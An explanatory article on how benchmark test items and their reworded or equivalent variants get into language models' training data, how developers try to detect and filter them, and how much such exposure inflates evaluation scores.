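# Pretraining Data Exposure as a Confound in Language Model Evaluation

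## What language models see before they are tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. They then test it, mostly on fixed sets of questions with known answers, and publish the share it gets right. Readers usually take that share as a measure of how the model will do on new problems. But sometimes the test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training text, which people outside the company can rarely inspect.

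*Exposure* is anything in a model's training data that is relevant to a test, from a word-for-word copy of a question to a large amount of text on the same subject. People who argue about exposure often mean different kinds of it.

### Training data and test data

Training starts with *pretraining*, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a *corpus*, the collection of text, code and images that its developer has gathered. In *post-training*, developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant or an agent.

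Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the scale of training data because the institute publishes all of it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents, and finally post-trained. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text at about 23.7 terabytes and all of the post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining count. Test questions can enter the data at any of these stages.

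A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, one of the most influential, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. GSM8K has word problems in school mathematics. A file of 14,000 questions is so small next to 24 terabytes of text that nobody would come across it by browsing.

Machine learning has an old rule for telling learning from memorization. As the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes it, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. A program that stored every training question with its answer would score 100% on those questions and be useless on any other, so only new questions can show whether a model has learned. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls the split perhaps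 the most important rule in the field, one that every first-year student learns, and describes such rules as protection against researchers fooling themselves.

The rule worked because the same party usually chose both the training set and the test set. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever designed an evaluation used to specify both. Today a model's developer picks its training data from the web and often keeps it private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. When the training data is private, only the developer can compare it with the tests.

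Machine learning researchers had long published their test sets online, though statisticians would have kept them secret. For years this did surprisingly little harm. On ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the 2010s, the ranking of models held up well when researchers tried the same models on other datasets, though the accuracy figures did not. But those models learned from a designated set of training images. Once developers began training on the web itself, any test published online could end up in the training data.

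### How test questions get into the training data

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways test material can enter pretraining data. The most obvious is through the test file itself. Benchmark writers post their questions on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face so that others can use them, and developers who scrape the web for training data may collect them too.

A test can also rest on material that was public before the test existed, and hiding the test file does not keep that material out of training data. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so even its unreleased questions are about text that any developer can train on. APPS, a programming benchmark described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022), draws its problems from contest sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode, where programmers also discuss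 solutions.

The remaining route is testing itself. When researchers test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives a copy of the questions and may store it and train a later model on it. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) raised this worry within months of ChatGPT's release. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed 255 papers and found that about 42% had leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a total of about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. This total covers items sent to the models and doesn't show how many, if any, OpenAI later used for training.

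Test questions may also enter the training data in altered form. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after a developer removes the original questions: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, and synthetic data (text generated by another model). This material is hard to track across several training stages. Zhang and colleagues write that developers' public reports often leave the stages unclear, and they suspect that internal records may be no better.

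### Kinds of exposure

One test item can illustrate the different kinds. Item 297 of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, requires a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list.

**Exact copies.** *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact duplicate as training data that contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. If item 297 is in the corpus with its solution, the model may simply reproduce the solution. *Train-test overlap* is the extent to which test items themselves appear in the training data. People commonly call this overlap *contamination* when they treat it as a fault.

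Researchers disagree about how much of a test item must leak before it counts as contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where only the question appears in the corpus, from input-and-label contamination, where the answer appears too. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "text" and "ground-truth" contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define contamination more narrowly, as any leak that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one test item. Their definition generally excludes a question that leaks without its answer, although they expect that training on it would still raise the score.

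Their definition is also broader in one respect, because it includes altered copies. The corpus may contain the answer without the question, a paraphrase, a different correct answer, or an open question turned into multiple choice with some wrong options added. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that 132 Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) were in the training data in a different format from the one used in the test.

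**Semantic duplicates.** A corpus may contain no copy of a benchmark item, even an altered one, but still contain different code that does the same job. Spiesberger and colleagues found such a case for item 297 in Olmo 3's training data, in a function written for another purpose. Its documentation describes the input as a list that may contain other lists and the output as a flattened list of all elements. The benchmark's solution works through the list with a stack (a pile of items still to be processed), whereas the function in the corpus calls itself on each inner list.

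A *semantic duplicate* is a training item that shares the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The training item may pose a more general problem, or supply only the insight that the test problem needs. *Decontamination*, the removal of training documents that match test items, usually looks for shared runs of words or characters, so it misses most semantic duplicates, which are common in real corpora.

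The definition is broad. Flattening a list is a standard programming exercise, so one could fairly say that a model that has seen it has just learned some Python. To answer this objection, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of some items from a benchmark. Scores also rose on the benchmark's other items, but mostly not on related benchmarks. That looks more like learning a test than learning a skill, though the researchers concede that the related benchmarks were imperfect comparisons.

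**Training on the test task.** A developer might avoid item 297 and everything equivalent to it, but still fill the corpus with thousands of other short exercises, each a one-line description followed by a Python function. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation task into training *training on the test task*. Some developers put question-and-answer templates or instructions with model responses into the pretraining data. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results, which can happen without anyone adding questions on purpose.

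Developers do much of this openly. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data in midtraining. SmolTalk2, a post-training dataset, contains synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set, which GSM8K's creators released for training. Neither team broke a rule, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that the practice is acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

*Task Contamination* (2023) had taken a stricter view. It argued that a claim of "zero-shot" performance (having seen no examples of a task) or "few-shot" performance (having seen only a handful) is false if the pretraining data contains examples of the task, whoever put them there. Palavalli and colleagues take a position in between. They don't call this exposure contamination, but they agree that it can undermine a zero-shot claim. The dispute is mostly about what the score is supposed to prove. A company can train its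 model on any amount of school mathematics and still claim that the model can do school mathematics, but not that the model worked it out unaided.

**Familiarity with words and subjects.** A model trained on a lot of Python will probably do better on item 297 than on the same exercise in an obscure programming language. Palavalli and colleagues sensibly don't count this kind of general language understanding as contamination, since acquiring it is the purpose of pretraining. It can still affect scores, though unevenly. *ConlangBench* (2026) tests translation to and from invented languages. For languages modelled on natural ones, scores rose with the frequency of the language's phrases in a corpus, but this was not true of some others, such as Tolkien's Sindarin.

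*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a Stanford project, made an early attempt to grade exposure. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models on 42 kinds of test and counted a model as contaminated if it had seen the test items or similar examples from the same distribution, whether or not the exposure was intentional. They called the contamination *strong* if the model had seen a great deal of such data and *weak* if it had seen only a marginal fraction. T0++, which its developers had fine-tuned on a mixture of 55 datasets, was rated strongly contaminated on six tests, including the question-answering benchmark BoolQ. GPT-3 was rated weakly contaminated on BoolQ and several others, based on overlaps that OpenAI had reported.

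These grades record how much a model saw but not what it saw. Deliberate training on a task can get a strong grade, while exposure to a few leaked test items with their answers would get a weak one, even though most people would consider the leak more serious. The absence of a grade also doesn't mean that a model had no exposure. Liang and colleagues wrote that they knew almost nothing about how some of the models were trained.

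### Hard cases

When a model must answer a factual quiz from memory, it can only know the capital of a country if that fact was in its training data. The quiz tests this exposure, so removing everything relevant from the corpus would make the quiz pointless. A search for matching passages will still flag such cases. Zhang and colleagues give an example from WikiFact, a test of facts from Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, where the match with a training corpus is a phrase about a swimming race at the 1896 Olympics. Such cases are one reason they prefer the word "overlap" and say that it is not necessarily bad.

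A quiz score can still mislead, because the quiz's thousand questions stand in for a much larger body of facts that the model might need. The score overstates the model's knowledge of those other facts if the developer's corpus covers the tested facts more thoroughly, for example because it contains the quiz or study notes written for it.

Training data can contain a benchmark's source passages without its questions. OpenAI's researchers flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP, as potentially contaminated for GPT-3. In every overlap they inspected by hand, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer, so they concluded that the model gained only background information. HELM's weak contamination mark for GPT-3 on QuAC rests on this sort of evidence. The conclusion is reasonable for reading comprehension,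 because the test supplies the passage anyway. It would not hold for a test that asks about a passage without supplying it, since the model's ability to answer may then depend entirely on having seen the passage in training.

*RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, acknowledges that models may have seen some of the papers in pretraining. To reduce the problem, it uses papers from 2024 for the test and rewrites the questions and answers so that they differ from the peer reviews they came from. It also argues that models are not reciting answers, because GPT-5 reached only 68.2% on its main measure of correctness and newer models did not consistently beat older ones. This is decent evidence against recitation but weaker evidence that prior reading contributed nothing, since a model could score 68% with the help of a paper it had read and 60% without it. Also, a 2024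 paper is new only to a model whose developer stopped collecting text before the paper appeared.

Models that search the web during a test may find its questions and answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used six medical benchmarks to study systems that run many searches before they answer. They distinguish search results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, their main test system came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 87% on the benchmark overall. They estimate that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4%.

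This leakage spoils a score in much the same way as training exposure, but the answer never became part of the model. Testers can prevent it by cutting off the web or blocking the offending pages, and they can check the search log to see whether it happened. Neither step changes what the model learned earlier. With search switched off, the same system scored 72% on MedMCQA. Much of the drop must come from losing the ability to do legitimate research, and exam questions in the training data may have raised even the 72%.

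### Why exposure is a confound

A *confound* is a factor that affects a measurement and differs between the things under comparison, so that its effect gets mixed up with the difference one wanted to measure. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A has seen none of them and answers 600 correctly, a score of 60%. Model B is weaker and would get 55% on questions it had not seen. But 300 of the questions were in its training data, and it gets 90% of those right. Its total is

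0.55 × 700 + 0.90 × 300 = 385 + 270 = 655,

or 65.5%. Anyone who looks only at the scores will pick B by more than five points, when A is better by five points on new problems, assuming that the 300 are no easier than the rest.

The reversal occurs even if B has seen far fewer than 300 questions. If *e* is the share of the test that B has seen, B's score is 0.55 + 0.35*e*, which passes A's 60% once *e* exceeds one seventh, or about 143 of the thousand questions.

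Exposure can also inflate scores without changing the ranking. If A had seen the same 300 questions and also got 90% of them right, it would score 69% and stay ahead of B. Both scores would overestimate performance on new problems, but the ranking would be right. Someone choosing between two models therefore needs to know whether their exposure differs, while predicting how well one model will do at a job requires knowing how much exposure it had. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares unequal exposure to an exam in which the weaker student has crammed harder.

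In the example, the comparison is easy to correct by removing the 300 questions and comparing the models on the other 700. This works because the 300 are known and the rest are clean. If B's developer had instead trained it on thousands of similar exercises, or on semantic duplicates that no one had found, there would be no clean set of 700 questions to use.

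## Measuring overlap between training data and test questions

Dropping the 300 questions that Model B had seen requires finding them in the training data. Anyone who has the corpus can search it, but researchers without it have to infer overlap from the model's behaviour, which is much less reliable. Most developers search for matching words, which takes little compute but misses a lot of overlap. Searching for matching meaning finds far more, but someone then has to decide which questions count as the same.

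### Matching words and characters

The best-known rule comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which compared GPT-3's training documents with its test items using *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words. Ignoring capitalization and punctuation, the paper labeled a test item "dirty" if it shared any *n*-gram with a training document and "clean" otherwise. The value of *n* depended on the length of a benchmark's items, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary language tests and a maximum of 13.

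Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question:

> A ferry carries 36 cars on each crossing and makes 5 crossings a day. How many cars does it carry in a week?

The question has 23 words, so it contains 23 − 13 + 1 = 11 runs of 13 words. The first goes from "a ferry" to "5 crossings a", and the last from "5 crossings a day" to "in a week". If a homework site in the corpus has the question word for word, all eleven runs match. If the site has "completes" instead of "makes", ten of them fail, but the last one matches, so the item is still dirty.

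The word "crossings", however, is in all eleven runs. If the site has "trips" there instead, nothing matches and the item is clean. A proper paraphrase passes even more easily:

> Each trip, a ferry takes 36 cars across the river. If it sails five times daily, what is its weekly total of cars?

This version shares at most two words in a row with the original. The answer is still 1,260, and a model that has learned to answer one version can answer the other.

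OpenAI had also used 13-grams to filter the data before training. The researchers cut out each matching run along with a window of 200 characters around it, and discarded any leftover piece shorter than 200 characters. They removed a whole document only if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. At first they had removed any document with even one match, but that threw out entire books when a Wikipedia article in a test quoted one line from them. They also ignored any 13-gram that appeared in more than ten training documents, since most of these were legal boilerplate or common cultural phrases. This exemption is sensible, but it would also leave in the training data any test question that had spread to a dozen websites.

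A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The researchers discovered this only when they measured the overlap afterwards, and by then retraining the model would have cost too much. They left several benchmarks out of the paper because almost every item overlapped with the training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) counts characters instead of words and treats a shared run of 50 characters as contamination. Fifty characters is usually shorter than 13 words, so this rule can find matches that the older one misses. The result can depend on whether spaces are counted. In the version of the ferry question with "trips", the unchanged opening is 53 characters long with spaces and 42 without, so it counts as contamination only if spaces are included.

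Developers also use *MinHash*, a quick way to estimate how alike two whole documents are. A program breaks each document into small pieces and runs every piece through a hash function, a formula that turns text into an arbitrary-looking number. It then keeps only the lowest number for each document. The chance that two documents *A* and *B* have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity,

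J(A, B) = (pieces in both) / (pieces in either),

so repeating the process with several hash functions gives an estimate of it. OpenAI used ten hash functions to remove near-identical documents from GPT-3's training data, which shrank it by about 10%. This works well for repeated web pages but badly for test questions. If the 23-word ferry question sits in a web page of 2,300 words, the similarity between question and page is about 0.01, even though the page contains a perfect copy.

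### What a match can be

Zhang and colleagues compared a range of benchmarks with The Pile, an open text collection of about 800 gigabytes, and sorted examples of the matches by type.

| Type of match | Benchmark | Text in common |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked question | MATH (competition mathematics) | A long sum that begins 2 − 4 + 6 − 8 |
| Leaked question | MMLU | A statement about normal subgroups in algebra |
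| News quotation | CivilComments (comments from news sites) | A sentence on the removal of Baltimore's Confederate statues |
| Book quotation | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | A line from a novel about M. Emanuel's three-year absence |
| Stock phrase | APPS | "The first line of the input contains a single integer n" |
| Stock phrase | LSAT (law school admission test) | "could be a complete and accurate list of the" |
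| Long name | EntityDataImputation (filling gaps in product data) | The full name of a Nikon camera lens |

People usually worry only about the first two rows, and even the second is uncertain. Its statement, that a normal subgroup of a normal subgroup is itself normal, is a false claim that algebra teachers often use as a trick question, so the copy in the Pile may come from a lecture handout rather than from MMLU.

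Matches on stock phrases are also hard to interpret. Thousands of programming problems describe their input in the same words as APPS, so a match on those words doesn't reveal the answer. The LSAT phrase doesn't reveal the answer to any particular puzzle either, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it suggests the corpus contains LSAT questions or something like them. In that case the model may have been trained on the format, which a search for leaked items isn't designed to measure.

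Multiple-choice tests also produce false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions with identical answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). An n-gram search that includes the options flags one question as a copy of the other. Readers can't tell from a percentage of "dirty" items whether most are leaked questions or false matches, so they need to see some of the matches.

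### Why two developers' figures are hard to compare

The altered ferry question, with "trips" for "crossings", is clean under the 13-gram rule. OpenAI had used a different measure for GPT-2. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as the percentage of a test's 8-grams that also appear in the training data. Eight of the question's sixteen 8-grams avoid the altered word, so by this measure it is 50% contaminated. The 13-gram rule gives the percentage of questions with any match, while the GPT-2 measure gives the percentage of 8-grams that match.

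Some developers use *skipgram* matching, which allows a few words inside a run to differ, so it would still find the altered ferry question. Others flag an item only if its overlap reaches a set minimum, whereas OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 needed only one shared run. The survey also describes Longest-Match, which counts only the words in the longest matching stretch, so scattered common phrases don't add up to a high score.

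Measured overlap also depends on the size of the corpus. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reused GPT-3's method on a corpus almost five times as large and warned that the extra text might produce more false positives. A larger corpus contains more names and stock phrases that can match a test question by accident, so its developer can report more overlap even if no additional test questions leaked.

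Overlap figures also depend on which data is searched. For GPT-3, OpenAI compared the tests with all of its filtered web text but trained the model on only 40% of it, so some of the "dirty" items may have matched documents that the model never saw. Other developers may search only the pretraining data or only the post-training data. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of compact models, searches both but uses different methods. For pretraining data, it matches 5-grams and gives rare ones more weight. For fine-tuning data, it searches by meaning, then a language model and later people check the candidates. It adds the two sets of matches together, which makes the total hard to compare with other developers' figures. Zhang and colleagues found that overlap figures can differ between models from the same developer for no clear reason.

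### One developer's filter

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a filter that removed documents containing five or more question-and-answer pairs copied word for word from a test. This suits multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, whose files list many short questions together, but it would not remove a forum post that quotes only four of them.

For longer test items, Anthropic split documents and tests into runs of 20 tokens and dropped any document that overlapped with a test by more than 40%. The card doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of the document's runs or of the test's, which makes a big difference when a short question appears in a long document. Anthropic also dropped documents containing canary strings, which are codes that some benchmark writers put in their files so that developers can filter them out. Staff then searched the remaining data for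 fragments of the benchmarks and found little contamination for many of them.

Questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, got through anyway. One of them asks for a probability as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms, and for the sum *m* + *n*. The model arrived at 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but it gave the sum as 237, the correct answer to the question. The numerator should have been 27,904, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128. A model that was only calculating would not have got from the wrong fraction to the right sum, so Anthropic suspected memorization. Its researchers checked the corpus and found that it still contained rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers.

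Contamination was still a concern with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's February 2026 system card, Anthropic refers readers back to the same description of its methods and warns that contamination may have inflated the AIME score of 99.79%.

### Searching by meaning

Researchers had known for years that rewording defeats this kind of filter. In 2023 Yang and colleagues deliberately used it to evade string matching. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test question, ran the result through a detector, and repeated this until the detector found no match. In their rewording of a GSM8K question about a woman who sells duck eggs, the ducks "produce" eggs rather than "lay" them and she "consumes" three for breakfast, and a 10-gram search finds no match. For programming tests they changed variable names and coding style, or translated the solution from Python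 into languages such as C and Java.

Researchers trained models on reworded test questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, a related model trained for code rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0% at the time. In the MMLU experiment, the models went through the reworded test sixteen times, far more exposure than accidental contamination would produce. The experiment shows that a corpus can pass an n-gram check and still contain a reworded copy of the whole test, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real corpora.

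For that, Yang and colleagues built a better detector and ran it on real training data. It starts with *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

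which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A search can rank every training passage by its similarity to a test question in this way, whatever words it uses.

However, two questions about the American Civil War will get similar vectors even if their answers are unrelated. A very high similarity threshold misses many paraphrases, while a lower one returns many questions that only share a subject. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to pick the closest few candidates for each test item, then asked a strong language model whether each candidate was a rewording. With this method they found 8–18% of HumanEval in samples of two popular pretraining datasets. They also found rewordings of HumanEval exercises in training data written by GPT-3.5, so a developer can contaminate a model without copying anything from the web.

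Another option, which takes less compute, is to compare the words themselves but accept near matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that does this on corpora of trillions of words, and lists 36 matches that an exact search had missed. One is an MMLU question that asks what "you" call three consecutive strikes in bowling, where the corpus has "we". The question is nine words long, so it cannot produce a 13-gram match, and the change leaves only six words in a row intact. The list also includes false positives and cases where only a question's template had leaked.

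### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-step search, embeddings and then a judge, to Olmo 3's training data. They used all of the post-training data and a 1% random sample of the pretraining and midtraining text, about 260 gigabytes altogether. Computing the embeddings alone took two days on eight high-end processors. They compared this data with four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (problems from programming contests), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles on a grid) and the murder mysteries in MuSR, where the model must name the culprit.

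For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the researchers looked at the closest 0.1% of passages in each of five datasets and took 100 of these. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each passage was a semantic duplicate of the item, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash had accepted. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches per dataset, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the single closest match would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR.

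To check the judge's accuracy, the researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, but when the training problem was a more general version of the test item, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. Because it missed duplicates more often than it wrongly accepted other pairs, the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds.

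That is less obvious than it sounds, because the headline figures count items with *at least one* duplicate. In the MBPP check, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If a judge with that error rate looks at 100 unrelated passages, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99,

so errors alone could produce a figure close to 100%. The MBPP result survives this objection. About 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far too many to be errors, and for 90% of the items the closest match alone was enough. The CodeForces result also looks fairly safe, since the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in that check.

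**What counts as a duplicate** matters more. A language model classified 63.2% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs as different problems solved by the same algorithm, and only about a quarter as restatements or paraphrases. For MBPP, 42.9% of the pairs shared only the algorithm, and in another 22.6% the training problem was a more general version of the test item. So for most of these pairs, one could again say that the model being tested has just learned some programming.

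Some of the matches would also be poor sources to copy answers from. MBPP's item 82 asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short C function that writes the formula's 4/3 as integer division. C rounds the result down to 1, so the function returns three quarters of the correct volume. The judge's instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

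The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also contained **exact copies** of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, including 70% or more of the larger puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. A simple n-gram search should find such copies, so the team's filter presumably did not cover this dataset or this benchmark. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, although reinforcement learning is supposed to raise such scores anyway.

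The researchers then tried out published filters on the semantic duplicates that they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

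These numbers are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which probably removed some of the easier cases. Anthropic's pipeline does worse than the older rules here because it requires much more overlap before it drops a document, so it keeps more uncontaminated text but also more reworded questions. Like most filters, none of these match by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed releases from seven developers, and every method the developers named was a form of string matching, with *n* from 10 to 20. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but gives no details.

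### Training on duplicates

Duplicates confound a score only if training on them changes it. In the training experiment mentioned earlier, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They created the "semantic" duplicates themselves, for example by generating a new story from the same murder plot. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the worked reasoning used in training. For each benchmark, they also tested the model on a related one that it had not been trained on: detective puzzles for MuSR, school science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

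| Trained on | Score before | Trained half after | Other half after | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 50.1 → 49.3 to 50.7 |
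| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries it had trained on and by just as much on mysteries it had not, so it can't simply have memorized the answers. Fine-tuning on passages that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates barely changed the score. The researchers call a gain that covers the whole benchmark but not related benchmarks *shallow generalization*.

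Part of the gain probably comes from the teacher. The model reached 87% on MuSR when Claude wrote the worked reasoning, but about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. MuSR's stories all come from the same generator, so training on a strong solver's reasoning for 125 of them prepares a model well for the rest. This is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task".

Results on the other benchmarks are less consistent. Training on semantic duplicates barely improved performance on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered duplicates made it worse. That experiment was limited because about half of the test was already in Olmo 3's training data before fine-tuning. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied items, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves of the test.

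The researchers ran a second experiment with a more realistic share of duplicates, since developers don't fine-tune only on test questions. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given item. They then took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through this mixture, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the *other* 125 mysteries than the same model trained on clean data. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. On the mysteries whose duplicates were in the mixture, the gains were 13 to 17 points.

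A gain of 10 to 11 points on unseen items is large enough to reorder a leaderboard. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 3 than for the Qwen models. Olmo 3 showed no difference on unseen items after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The researchers call the rate of duplicates "natural", but that is true only of MBPP, whose short exercises programmers have written out many times. They found no duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched, so the experiment probably overstates how many duplicates a real corpus would hold for a benchmark of long and unusual problems.

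The claim that the gains are shallow relies on results from related benchmarks, which are weak evidence for it. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gets about 24%. Scores on a test that hard can stay flat even if the model's detective reasoning has improved. School science questions have little to do with logic grids. HumanEval is the best match of the three because it tests the same skill as MBPP at a level the model can handle, and its score rose by nearly 12 points, more than on MBPP. In the second experiment, Qwen3-8B also improved a little on the detective puzzles. The experiments therefore provide good evidence, at least for MuSR, that duplicates raise scores on a benchmark's unseen items, but only weak evidence that the model learns nothing more general.

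The study also leaves open how common semantic duplicates are in the training data of leading developers, and how much effect they have there. The search covered only 1% of the pretraining text of one family of models, and probably missed many duplicates in the rest. Commercial corpora are larger and often contain text that a model has deliberately rephrased, which should make semantic duplicates more common. But the experiments introduced duplicates only during fine-tuning, when small models were trained on them several times. The same duplicates might have a much weaker effect when scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

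## How much exposure changes a score

A search of the training data can show that a test item was in it, but not how much seeing the item changed the model's score. The model may have answered the item incorrectly despite having seen it, or might have answered it correctly without having seen it.

For a single item, the effect of exposure is

effect = (accuracy on the item with exposure) − (accuracy on the same item without exposure),

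with everything else about the model and the test held the same. For Model B in the earlier example, the average effect on the questions it had seen was 90 − 55 = 35 points.

The 55% in the example was an assumption. In practice nobody can observe that figure, because B trained on those questions and there is no second B that didn't. To estimate it, researchers can either compare the exposed items with other items or train the second model. The comparison is much cheaper, and developers have usually chosen it.

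### Comparing matched and unmatched items

Suppose a model gets 80% of the items that match its training data and 60% of the rest. The gap of 20 points has two parts:

gap = effect of exposure on the matched items + gap that would exist without any exposure.

If the matched items are easier, and the model would have got 75% of them right anyway, exposure added only 5 points. This problem is common because standard exercises and questions about famous events appear on many websites, which makes them more likely to match. The same websites also contain plenty of ordinary material on the subject, which can help the model answer these questions even if it hasn't seen them.

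The bias can also hide a real effect. A long question contains more n-grams, so it is more likely to match something in the pretraining data, and it may also be harder. Suppose a model scores 60% on the unmatched items and would have scored 50% on the matched items without exposure. If exposure added 10 points, both groups would score 60% and the effect would seem to be zero.

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) tried to make this comparison more sensitive with ConTAM, a method based on the *estimated performance gain*, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on its clean part. They tested seven models on 13 benchmarks with several matching rules and, for each model and benchmark, chose the cut-off that gave the statistically clearest gain. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on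 Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Developers had mostly reported negligible effects from contamination.

ConTAM was a useful correction, because a loose matching rule fills the "contaminated" group with false matches and dilutes any real effect. But choosing the rule with the clearest gain may also favour rules that happen to pick out easy items. The researchers acknowledge this risk and describe their analysis as correlational. Their method also can't show that exposure had no effect, because it treats matches without a gain as false positives.

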